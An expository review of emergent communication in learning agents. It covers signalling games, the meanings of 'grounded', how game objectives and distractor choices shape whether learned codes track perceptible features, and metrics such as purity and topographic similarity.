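# Grounded or arbitrary: testing what the signals of learning agents are based on

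## What makes a learned signal grounded or arbitrary

Emergent communication is the study of signals that agents invent for themselves. Researchers give two or more agents, usually small neural networks, a task that none of them can do alone and a channel for exchanging symbols that have no preset meaning. With enough training, the agents often learn to use the symbols consistently and solve the task, but this does not show what the symbols stand for. Some learned signals depend on things that anyone looking at the same scene could pick out, such as colours and shapes, and some, like drawings, even look like their objects. Others are codes that work only between the agents that invented them. Telling these apart is difficult partly because researchers use the word "grounded" in at least three ways, and a signal can be grounded in one sense but not in the others.

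### The signalling game

The standard setting comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, which *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) describes as the source of the formal foundation for much of this work. One player, the sender, sees which of several states the world is in and sends a message. The other, the receiver, sees only the message and has to act. Each state has one correct action, and both players earn the same reward when the receiver takes it, so neither gains from misleading the other. The messages have no meaning at the start.

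The smallest case has two states and two messages. The players succeed every time if they pair message 1 with state 1 and message 2 with state 2, or if they do the reverse. Neither arrangement is better, but once the players have settled on one, a player who switches alone makes both fail. Lewis took this as a model of convention in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his analysis as saying that a convention is an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is self-perpetuating because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform, and arbitrary because some incompatible alternative would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the right is the standard example. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's analysis as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

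Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the convention, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Such knowledge is hard to attribute to a small neural network. Work on learning agents fits better with a proposal by the philosopher Tyler Burge, who placed the arbitrariness of a convention in the "logic of the situation" and not in the minds of those who follow it. The players also don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Bertrand Russell remarked that one can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" voting to call a cow a cow. Brian Skyrms later showed, in work that *The rise and evolution of a referential code* cites, that evolution or simple reinforcement learning can produce a signalling convention without prior agreement.

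### How neural agents learn to play

Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, give a clear version of the usual method. The sender is a network that turns a target object into a list of numbers and then emits symbols one at a time from a fixed alphabet. The receiver is a separate network, with no weights in common with the sender. It turns the message and each of five candidate objects into lists of numbers and tends to choose the candidate whose numbers best match those of the message. A correct choice earns both agents a reward R of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. Training then adjusts all the weights so as to increase

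R × [log p(message | target) + log p(choice | message, candidates)],

together with a term that keeps the agents exploring. After a success, both networks become slightly more likely to repeat what they just did. After a failure R is zero and this part of the rule changes nothing. Early messages are close to random, but whenever one happens to precede a correct choice the association gains strength, and over many rounds these accidents harden into a protocol: the whole mapping from inputs to messages, and from messages to actions. Different accidents lead to different protocols, which is one reason why agents often fail with partners from another training run.

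In a discrimination game, the receiver picks the target out of several candidates. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a deliberately simple version, with one message per round and networks of one hidden layer. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the input from the message alone. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) points out that the usual training objective in effect maximises the mutual information between inputs and messages, or how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the input. This quantity depends on which inputs share a message, regardless of which message it is.

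*From Signals to Structure* (2026) uses language models as the players instead of neural networks trained from scratch. The models keep what they have learned in a private notebook or in a window of recent rounds. The rules are the same, and the messages still start without agreed meanings.

### Form: icon and symbol

Signals can be classified by whether they look or sound like what they stand for. The American philosopher Charles Peirce sorted signs by what connects them to their objects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* traces the scheme through his career. An icon shares some quality with its object, as a portrait does. An index has a physical or causal connection to it, as smoke has to fire. A symbol depends on a convention, and most words are symbols. Ferdinand de Saussure made the arbitrariness of words a central principle of linguistics. If all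 English speakers agreed to swap the words "dog" and "cat", the language would work as well as before. If they swapped drawings of the two animals instead, the drawings would no longer help people by resembling what they stand for.

Peirce came to doubt that pure icons exist, and by 1903 he thought that a single sign could mix all three kinds of connection. Experiments with people support this view. Verhoef, Roberts and Dingemanse (2015), in *Emergence of systematic iconicity*, had 202 visitors to a science festival communicate about pictures of animals by sliding a finger along a bar that controlled the pitch of a whistle. An eel lying diagonally across the picture has an obvious whistle, since the pitch can rise or fall along the line of its body, but a seahorse has no obvious whistle. They estimated with a statistical model that listeners correctly identified the right-facing eel 56% of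 the time and the left-facing seahorse 35% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

A sender can whistle the left-facing eel by tracing its body, which gives a rising pitch, or by following the direction it swims, which gives a falling one. Both whistles resemble the eel, so the pair still has to settle on one, and listeners identified this eel correctly only 44% of the time. Even the "obvious" whistle assumes that time runs from left to right, as it does for people who read in that direction. Some pairs then used the eel's falling pitch for the right-facing seahorse, which it doesn't resemble, so it makes sense there only by analogy.

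Resemblance also needs someone to perceive it. In *The benefits of one-sided iconicity*, Kaklamanis, Snider and Roberts (2025) asked pairs of students to communicate about six fruits and vegetables. In one condition, the sender chose colours and the receiver saw them. In another, the sender placed a dot on a blank field, which depicts a fruit or vegetable poorly. In the third, the sender chose colours but the receiver saw only dots, and neither knew of the mismatch. Pairs who shared the colours finished in ten minutes on average, about a third of the time the others took. Pairs in which only the sender had colours had an initial advantage over pairs with dots, apparently because a colour gave the sender a fixed point to return to. On the success score, that advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for games that ended early. In the mismatched condition,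 the same signal was iconic for the sender and arbitrary for the receiver, so a claim that a signal is iconic is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

### Meaning: what the signal follows

A signal can be arbitrary in form but grounded in a meaning that anyone could check. The word "dog" does not sound like a dog, but English speakers use it for animals that someone who knows no English can also see and tell apart from cats. Suppose instead that a sender has learned to send one message when a certain pixel in the corner of an image is bright and another when it is dark. The message reliably depends on the image, and a receiver that has learned the same rule can use it to pick out the target. But it does not correspond to anything a person looking at the image would notice. Trained pairs of senders and receivers have succeeded at this task even with images of random noise.

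A signal's form and meaning vary independently. If the sender made its message longer as the corner pixel grew brighter, the form would mirror the quantity it stood for, as a bar on a chart does, but the meaning would be just as obscure to an onlooker.

The word "grounded" comes from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside a computer can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more characters and never to the things the words name. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) revisit the question for language models and distinguish five notions of grounding that the literature tends to conflate: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative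 and epistemic. They argue that the referential notion, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it picks out, is central to Harnad's problem.

Unlike the dictionary reader, the sender in a signalling game receives an image or a list of attributes, and its messages depend on that input. Lazaridou and colleagues write that their symbols, which have no meaning beforehand, "get grounded during the game". In that broad sense, every successful protocol is grounded, including the pixel code. The narrower question is which features of the input the messages depend on, and whether an observer outside the pair could detect them. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes inventing any protocol that solves a task from turning a new word into a stable, shared mapping over perception.

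A signal with a grounded meaning can still be unreadable to a newcomer. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which two people refer to the same figures repeatedly. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". People who missed the early rounds often cannot follow the short version, even though they can see the figures. Because the figures are visible, an outsider could learn the label from a few examples, but a label for the brightness of a pixel would be much harder to learn this way.

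### Grounded as opposed to conventional

Researchers who study coordination use "grounded" in another way, for information that does not depend on any agreement between the players. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain the idea in *Off-Belief Learning* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints. When a partner marks a card as green, the rules guarantee that it is green, whoever the partner is, so the card's colour is grounded information. If two players have agreed to hint at a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint also tells them that the card is playable, but that information is conventional because it depends on their agreement.

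The distinction has a precise form. A player who wants to work out the hidden state of the game from what has happened so far would normally ask two things about each possible history τ: how likely it was to produce the player's own observations, and how likely it was to lead the partner to act as the partner did. Hu and colleagues define the grounded belief by leaving the partner's behaviour out:

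B(τ) ∝ P(τ) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | τ),

where oₜ is what the player observed at step t. A convention is a regularity in how a partner's actions depend on what the partner privately knows, so it can enter a player's beliefs only through the factor that this formula omits.

The same paper illustrates this with a toy game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light bulb without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal himself. The bulb earns 10 points for a pair that has settled whether "on" means cat or dog. Removing the barrier earns only 5 after the deduction, but it needs no prior understanding. If "on" means dog, the lit bulb is conventional in the coordination sense, as the English word "dog" is, even though both refer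 to something visible.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how far Hanabi players go beyond grounded information. They compute each played card's chance of failure from what the rules guarantee, average these chances, and subtract the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to take past actions only at face value, 21.68 for the agents in the same family with the most room for convention, and 26.16 for human players from an online community that teaches its own system of conventions. The humans differ from the agents mainly in a small class of hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, which no rule of the game could explain. Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that the measure is only suggestive, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces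 a positive difference.

### Four objects and 24 codes

In a small example, we can count all the possible mappings from objects to messages. The sender sees one of four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. It sends one of four messages: aa, ab, ba or bb. The receiver must then pick out the object from all four. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) works through the same case with boxes in place of squares. Each object can take any of the four messages, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. In 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them, every object has a different message.

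| Object | A compositional code | A holistic code | An ambiguous code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | ba | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab | aa |
| Blue circle | ba | aa | bb |
| Blue square | bb | bb | bb |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In eight of the 24 one-to-one codes, one letter gives the colour and the other gives the shape. Ren and colleagues call the other 16 holistic. Each letter in a one-to-one code divides the four objects into two pairs in one of three ways, by colour, by shape, or crosswise, with the red circle and the blue square in one pair. The two letters must divide the objects differently, which leaves 3 × 2 choices, and each letter can label its two pairs in two ways, which makes 24 codes. The eight compositional codes are those in which neither letter divides the objects crosswise.

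All 24 codes solve the task perfectly. If a pair using one of them swaps aa and bb, both in what the sender emits and in how the receiver responds, every round ends as it did before. The mutual information also stays the same, since it is 2 bits for each of the 24 codes when the four objects are equally frequent. Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that one cannot tell compositional codes from holistic ones by performance in the game.

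An imperfect score is even less informative. The remaining 232 mappings give at least two objects the same message, so the pair loses some rounds, but it can lose very few when the receiver chooses among only a few candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues found that agents limited to two symbols per message used only 31 messages for 363 concepts and still chose correctly 92% of the time.

The 24 codes work equally well, but some may be more likely to arise than others. Hawkins and colleagues say the same of human conventions, which require more than one solution that would work as well, though some solutions may be much likelier than others. The philosophers Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor go further and treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. If training produced all 24 codes equally often, it would take log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, to specify which one a pair had learned.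 If it produced only the compositional ones, 3 bits would be enough, and the protocol would be less arbitrary, though still arbitrary.

Two agents can also succeed without interpreting a message the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) places the sender and receiver in separate environments, where they share little besides the signal and the reward, so it records agreement in interpretation separately from success.

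Even the complete table of a code does not determine what its messages mean. Suppose the agents always see the same picture of each of the four objects, and a certain corner pixel happens to have a different brightness in each picture. A sender that responds to colour and shape and a sender that responds only to the corner pixel can both produce exactly the messages in the compositional column, and the receiver scores perfectly with either. Their messages can differ only when the pictures change, for instance when the red circle appears against a lighter background.

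## Choosing a game in which success requires grounded signals

The designer of a game decides whether the pictures change, which determines whether a sender can rely on a corner pixel. The designer also decides what the receiver has to do with a message and which wrong candidates, or distractors, it has to rule out. These choices affect whether agents can succeed with a private code, one that works only between agents trained together. *CtD* (2026) names discrimination games, often called referential games, and reconstruction games as the most common set-ups, and the two reward different things.

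### The same photograph or a different one

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained agents on photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, both agents saw the same two photographs. The sender knew which one was the target and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver had to pick the target. Both agents received the output of a vision network already trained to label photographs, rather than raw pixels. After training, the receivers picked the target in 99% or 100% of test rounds, whatever the design of the sender.

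Some senders used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object. Two can be enough because the sender sees both photographs, so the symbols could mean something like "the brighter one" and "the darker one". More generally, Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a sender that sees the distractors can tailor its message to them, while one that sees only the target needs a message that works against distractors in general.

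To find out what the symbols were based on, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then calculated the groups' purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group, using 20 broad categories such as weapons and mammals. Purity ranged from 19% to 46%, always well above what a random assignment of symbols would give, and even the two-symbol codes seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things. But purity was far from 100%, and the agents that could play with random noise had been trained on this game.

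In a second version of the game, the two agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The photographs differed because, in game theory, players can coordinate only on facts that are common knowledge between them. The agents therefore could not build a code on details that only one of them saw, such as the corner pixel of the Chihuahua photograph.

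The agents still succeeded in 92% to 100% of rounds. In all four configurations that the two experiments share, purity was four to seven percentage points higher than in the same-photograph game, as Lazaridou and colleagues expected. However, the purity expected by chance also changed, and the margin over chance grew in only one configuration and shrank in the other three. The argument for using different photographs is therefore stronger than this measurement of its effect. The argument is also limited because different photographs of the same kind of object can have other things in common. If most of the dogs stand on grass, a message about green will work in both games.

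### What each objective rewards

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, compare the two objectives mathematically. When there are fewer messages than inputs, some inputs have to share a message, and they ask whether those inputs have anything in common. They call a protocol semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs drawn at random. Treating each input as a point in space, with squared distance as the measure of difference, the condition is

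E[Var(X | m)] < Var(X).

The right side is the variance of all the inputs, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The left side is the average variance among inputs that share a message, weighted by how often the sender uses each message. The difference between the two sides is the variance that the messages explain.

In a reconstruction game, the loss is the squared distance between the receiver's answer and the true input. For any given sender, the receiver does best by answering each message with the mean of all the inputs that get that message. What remains of the loss is then

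Σₘ pₘ × Var(X | m),

where pₘ is the probability of message m. This is the left side of the definition. Since the total variance is fixed, a sender that minimises the loss also maximises the explained variance. If any protocol available to the sender explains some of the variance, the best one must too, so every optimal protocol is semantically consistent. The quantity is also the one that k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into compact groups, tries to minimise.

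The discrimination game works differently. The ideal receiver rules out every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message and guesses among the rest. If k candidates remain, including the target, it is right with probability 1/k and its loss is log k. When the game draws d − 1 distractors independently of the target, the number that happen to share its message follows a binomial distribution, and the average loss is

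Σₘ pₘ × E[log(1 + Binomial(d − 1, pₘ))].

Only the message probabilities appear in this expression, not the inputs themselves. With one distractor, it reduces to a constant times Σₘ pₘ², the probability that two inputs drawn at random get the same message. The loss is lowest when the sender uses all its messages equally often, regardless of which inputs get which message. A sender could assign each input a message at random, and as long as each message came up equally often, some receiver could achieve the best possible score with it.

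For example, suppose the red and blue circles and squares are described by two coordinates, the first 0 for red and 1 for blue, and the second 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. The sender now has only two messages. The total variance is 0.5, because each object lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the centre, (0.5, 0.5).

| How the two messages divide the objects | Discrimination accuracy, one distractor | Variance left within groups |
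|---|---|---|
| Red objects, blue objects | 75% | 0.25 |
| Red circle with blue square, red square with blue circle (the diagonal) | 75% | 0.5 |
| Red circle alone, the other three together | 69% | 0.33 |

Under either of the first two codes, an independently drawn distractor has a different message from the target half the time, and the receiver is then certain to be right. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. If the distractor can never be the same object as the target, accuracy rises to 83% for both codes. In a reconstruction game, however, grouping by colour halves the variance, while the diagonal grouping does not reduce it at all. Both diagonal groups have their mean at the centre, so the receiver should give the same answer to either message. The uneven code in the last row is worse than the diagonal code for discrimination but better for reconstruction.

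Semantic consistency follows from the reconstruction objective, which penalises guesses close to the target less than distant ones. But in many games that researchers call reconstruction games, the receiver assigns a probability to every possible input and gets credit only for the probability of the exact target. Ben Zion and colleagues classify these games as a form of discrimination with the whole dataset as candidates. The best protocols for these games maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages, which does not depend on the distance between inputs.

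Even when a reconstruction game favours a grounded meaning, the form of the signals remains arbitrary, just as swapping aa and bb made no difference to a pair's score. Denamganaï proves the same for systems in which one network describes a language model's internal activity in English and another rebuilds the activity from the description. If both networks relabel consistently, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the text would be misled.

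Ben Zion and colleagues show that limits on the receiver can further constrain the form of messages. If the receiver is reasonably accurate and a small change in the message can change its answer only a little, then inputs with similar messages must also be more alike than random inputs. This holds for reconstruction but not for discrimination. Their experiments on this point were inconclusive because, when they compared groups of related messages with a random baseline, reconstruction gave the larger improvement on one set of images and discrimination on the other.

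### Coloured shapes and handwritten digits

In theory, a discrimination game permits inconsistent protocols, but this doesn't mean that agents will learn them. To test whether they do, Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on two sets of images. Shapes contains images of one object with a random shape, colour, size, position and rotation, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from an alphabet of ten. The researchers tested all agents on picking the target out of 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction counted as the choice.

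They also measured message variance, the average variance among images with the same message. This tends to be low when each message covers few images, whether or not those images are alike. They therefore compared each protocol with a shuffled version, which kept the number of images per message but assigned the images at random.

| Images | Training game | Accuracy | Message variance | Shuffled baseline |
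|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 88% | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| MNIST | Discrimination, distractors always a different digit | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 |

On Shapes, the agents trained on discrimination were almost twice as accurate as those trained on reconstruction, but their messages were much less consistent. Their message variance was 18% below the shuffled baseline, compared with 48% for reconstruction. Choosing between the protocols by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one whose messages reveal less about what the images have in common. Topographic similarity, a common measure of whether similar inputs get similar messages, was also higher for reconstruction (0.34, compared with 0.09 for discrimination). On MNIST, reconstruction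 was better on both accuracy and consistency.

The discrimination agents beat their shuffled baselines, so their messages were less arbitrary than the theory allows. They also used fewer distinct messages than the reconstruction agents, although the discrimination loss favours using as many as possible. Both results suggest that the protocol depends on the networks and the training process as well as the objective.

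The researchers also calculated purity, the share of images that show the most common digit for their message. Reconstruction produced almost perfect purity on MNIST even though the agents never saw the labels, while ordinary discrimination produced much lower purity. The game with distractors of a different digit had the largest improvement over its shuffled baseline in purity but the smallest in message variance. A message that means "seven" is perfectly pure but can still leave a lot of variance, because sevens come in many shapes. On Shapes, the researchers scored each message by colour or shape, whichever was purer, and reconstruction scored only slightly higher than discrimination (57% against 50%). They add that the number of images per message strongly affects these figures.

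The theoretical results have two main limits. They describe the best possible protocols, which training may never reach, and they assume an unrestricted receiver, one that can learn any rule. The discrimination result still holds when the receiver has to score each candidate separately, as most real receivers do, but Ben Zion and colleagues leave open whether tighter restrictions would push the agents towards consistency.

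Second, they use Euclidean distance as a stand-in for difference in meaning. Distances between raw pixels can be a poor guide because moving a shape slightly changes many pixels. For their measurements, the researchers used distances between the outputs of a trained image network, which reduces the problem but makes the result depend on what that network represents. The definition is also easy to satisfy. A code for the brightness of one corner pixel counts as semantically consistent if that pixel varies independently of the others, because images that agree on it are very slightly closer together than random ones. A reconstruction game discourages such a code only because other codes explain more of the variance. For the same reason, it can favour a message about a large grey background over one about a small object in front of it.

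### Choosing the distractors

The main discrimination result assumes that the game draws the distractors independently of the target. Other rules change what the agents need to communicate. If the distractor always has the other colour, the colour code for the four objects gives 100% accuracy, while the diagonal code stays at 75%. If the distractor always has the target's colour but a different shape, the colour code falls to chance, at 50%. A shape code then gives 100%, but so does the diagonal code. Making the candidates more alike therefore removes one easy solution but does not ensure that the agents find the one a person would choose.

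Ben Zion and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. When there is one distractor and its label always differs from the target's, the loss is proportional to the probability that two random inputs share a message but not a label. It falls to zero if the sender uses each message for only one label. When the distractors always share the target's label, the sender gains by giving different messages to inputs with the same label, so the researchers expect the messages to carry little information about the labels.

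Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, varied the distractors in a game that used photographs of everyday scenes. If the target showed a giraffe, the nine distractors could be random photographs, photographs from nine other categories, photographs from the same broad category, such as a cow, or photographs of other giraffes. The researchers designed the last version to encourage detailed messages. Accuracy was lowest in that version, as expected of a harder test, at 71% against 77% to 80% in the others. But its agents also used the smallest share of the available vocabulary, 56% against 66% to 73%, and their messages were the least varied. These figures measure how varied the messages were, not their content, so they cannot show whether the agents distinguished the giraffes by something a person would notice.

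In *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024) separated the choice of distractor from the choice of target picture. Each computer-generated picture shows a cube or a sphere that is large or small, red or blue, at the top or bottom, and on the left or right. Pictures that share all five features belong to the same category, but they can differ in details such as lighting and background shade. The researchers trained 40 pairs of agents on each of three games.

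Two scores summarize the results. The category score is the probability that the receiver prefers a new picture from the sender's category to one from another category, so 0.5 is chance. For the abstractness score, the receiver chooses between the sender's actual picture and another from the same category, and the score is twice the probability it gives to the other one. An abstractness score near 0 means the message identifies one particular picture, and a score near 1 means the receiver cannot tell the two apart.

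| Receiver's target | Distractor | Category score | Abstractness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another picture from the category | From another category | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The sender's own picture | From another category | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| The sender's own picture | Any picture | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The first and last rows are about as expected, but the middle row surprised the researchers. Both agents saw the same picture, so they could have relied on its background shade, and the researchers had expected them to. Early in training the agents did communicate mostly about individual pictures, but over 1,000 rounds they gradually moved towards the categories. The loss that Ben Zion and colleagues derived does not explain this shift, because a separate message for every picture would satisfy it just as well as one for every category. The networks' own tendencies may have caused the shift, and it may not happen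 with less tidy pictures.

Choosing distractors from other categories requires someone to sort the pictures first. Bernard and colleagues therefore tried a substitute in the third game, an additional network that took the message as input and generated a fake picture to fool the receiver. It is easy to fake a picture that matches a message about background shade, so the agents had an incentive to signal something else. Abstractness rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and the category score did not change. This is a real improvement, but the results are still far from those of the other two games.

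### Giving each agent its own view

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) studies when agents resort to hashing. A hash is a short code computed from the pixel values that identifies an image without describing it. In the game, the receiver had to find the target among 128 small photographs from ten classes, such as cars, using a message of at most five symbols. The receiver ranked all 128 photographs, and Mihai and Hare calculated the average rank of those in the target's class. A perfect hash would give an average rank of about 60, since photographs of the same class would be scattered through the list. A message that fully captured the class would give an average of about 7.

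Agents that learned to see from scratch found the right photograph 94% of the time, with an average rank of 57, so they were close to pure hashing. Agents with a vision network already trained on human labels did slightly worse at the game, at 90%, but had an average rank of 46, so some of the meaning in their messages came from the labels rather than the game. The agents in Lazaridou and colleagues' work also had such a network, so labels may account for some of the meaning in their messages too.

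Mihai and Hare then changed what the agents saw. The figures below are for agents that learned to see from scratch.

| What the agents saw | Correct choices | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph | 94% | 57 |
| Sender's copy with random noise | 94% | 57 |
| Sender's copy randomly rotated | 92% | 56 |
| Separate random crops and colour changes for each agent | 72% | 42 |

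Noise made no difference and rotation made little difference. Mihai and Hare suggest that when only the sender's picture changes, the sender might learn to undo the change, but neither agent can easily do this when both pictures change separately. Bernard and colleagues also tried adding noise and found that it only made training less reliable.

Feng, An and Lu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, tested whether agents need different views or just more varied pictures. Each picture shows two shapes, one above, beside or diagonally above the other. Five shapes and four positions give 100 combinations, and they kept 20 for testing. One group of agents always saw the same picture of each combination. A second group saw new pictures every time, with varying size, rotation and position, but the sender and receiver saw the same one. In a third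 group, the sender and receiver saw separately generated pictures.

The second group did well on new combinations as long as both agents saw the same picture. When the agents saw separate pictures, the first and second groups failed, while the third reached almost 80%, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers then trained new receivers to name the combinations from the senders' messages. These receivers were right 91% of the time with senders from the third group, but only 32% with the second and 33% with the first. Varied pictures alone brought no improvement on this test, so the third group's advantage came from the difference between the two agents' views. Noise alone was not enough either, since all the pictures contained it.

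The third group did worse when Feng and colleagues used a pretrained vision network that had learned to give similar outputs for different pictures of the same combination. The agents did well in training but poorly on new combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is likely because the network had already removed the differences between the two pictures. The agents therefore received nearly identical inputs and were in effect playing the same-picture game again, with the network's output in place of pixels. Results from Mihai and Hare point weakly in the same direction. In a version of their game with an additional task, a network pretrained in a similar way improved the average rank from 43 to 40 when only the sender's picture changed, but worsened it slightly, from 37 to 39, when both pictures did.

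In that additional task, the sender had to work out how far its photograph had been rotated, which is difficult without recognising the object. With noise and rotation applied to the sender's photograph, the task lowered the average rank from 56 to 43, about as much as separate crops and colour changes had. Agents given both the task and separate views had the best average rank of any in the study, 37, but found the right photograph only 53% of the time.

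Even these messages contain more than the class. A message containing only the class would put the right photograph among the receiver's top five choices 36% of the time, while the agents' messages did so 92% of the time. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the extra information could be either a property such as colour or a hash that survives cropping, and that their measures cannot distinguish the two.

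Lazaridou and colleagues had used a more direct second task. In half of its training rounds, the sender labelled photographs with their English names, using the same symbols as in the game. Purity rose to 70%. In a follow-up with new images, most of which showed nothing from the labelled categories, people who saw the corresponding English word picked the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, the sender chose "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants understood. Unlike the changes to pictures and distractors, labelling also ties the form of the signals to a convention outside the pair, but by supplying part of a human language.

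### When the game becomes too hard

Each change that rules out an easy code also makes the game harder to learn. Künkele and Dobnik (2025) show in *Learning to Refer* how quickly this can become a problem. They used computer-generated 3D scenes and controlled the shape, size and colour of every object. The sender received a separate image of each object and knew which one was the target. The receiver saw the whole scene and had to mark the target's location. The score was the probability the receiver assigned to the correct area.

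They compared each result with the score of a receiver that got random messages. This receiver scored 62% with one distractor, 50% with four, and 42% with six to nine, so a score of 60% can mean that the agents have communicated nothing. With one distractor, most combinations of message length and vocabulary size led to scores above 90%. With four distractors, only a minority led to higher scores than random messages did, though the best reached 84%. In the most crowded scenes, where the target differed from the other objects only in colour, just two combinations succeeded, with scores of 64% and 68%.

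The networks' difficulty lay mainly in developing a shared code from scratch, since they could handle these scenes in English. When Künkele and Dobnik trained the same receiver on English descriptions, it scored 95% in the colour scenes. The same type of sender, trained separately, produced a completely correct description 93% of the time. In the two successful cases, the messages most likely conveyed colour, because it was the only controlled feature that set the target apart. But Künkele and Dobnik did not analyse the messages, and the sender's images of the objects could have differed in other ways, such as lighting or background.

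## Measuring what the messages say about the inputs

In most games, unlike Künkele and Dobnik's colour scenes, the inputs differ in several ways at once. After training, the researcher therefore starts by showing the sender many inputs with known features, recording the messages, and looking for a relationship between the messages and the features. The usual measures are purity, mutual information and topographic similarity. They need different data and can give conflicting results for the same protocol.

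### What each measure needs

Purity, the share of inputs that belong to the most common category for their message, needs a category label for every input:

purity = (1/N) × Σₘ max꜀ n(m, c),

where N is the number of inputs and n(m, c) is the number of inputs in category c that get message m. Purity is 100% when no message covers more than one category.

Mutual information, here between the message and a single feature such as colour, needs the value of that feature for every input:

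I(M; F) = Σ p(m, f) × log₂ [p(m, f) / (p(m) p(f))].

The mutual information between a message and a feature is zero when the two are independent. Researchers can also calculate it for one position in the message at a time. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, did this with agents that watched videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. The ball's elasticity and friction each had five possible values, and each message had two symbols. In the protocols that divided the two properties most clearly between the symbols, the first symbol had a mutual information of 1.08 with elasticity and the second 1.32 with friction, with little overlap. Only 43 of 80 training runs with two agents passed Kaszyński's threshold for such a division.

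Topographic similarity requires a distance between inputs and a distance between messages, but no categories. For every pair of inputs, the researcher measures the distance between the inputs and the distance between their messages, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Message distance is usually the number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) point out in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* that neuroscientists use the same method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare stimuli with brain activity. Message variance, which Ben Zion and colleagues used, also needs distances between inputs but ignores distances between messages.

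### Topographic similarity for four objects

The red and blue circles and squares form six pairs. For each pair, the table counts how many features differ, and how many letters differ under the compositional code (aa, ab, ba, bb) and under the holistic code (ba, ab, aa, bb) from the earlier example.

| Pair | Features that differ | Letters, compositional code | Letters, holistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
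| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each column has four 1s and two 2s. The 1s share rank 2.5, which is 1 below the mean rank of 3.5, and the 2s share rank 5.5, which is 2 above it. To get the correlation, we multiply these deviations pair by pair, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations in one column, which is 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. For the compositional code, the products add up to 12, so the score is 1. For the holistic code, they add up to −6, so the score is −0.5.

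Every other one-to-one code has one of these two scores. The messages aa and bb differ in both letters, as do ab and ba. Of the 24 codes, 8 assign each of these pairs to two objects that differ in both features, and they score 1. The other 16 assign each pair to two objects that differ in only one feature, and they score −0.5.

Even the 8 codes with a perfect score are arbitrary in form. Swapping "a" and "b" throughout leaves every distance unchanged, so the score does not determine which symbol means red.

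### What counts as a high score

A score means little unless the researcher knows what the same messages would score by chance. The standard check is to randomly shuffle the messages across inputs, keeping the number of times each one occurs.

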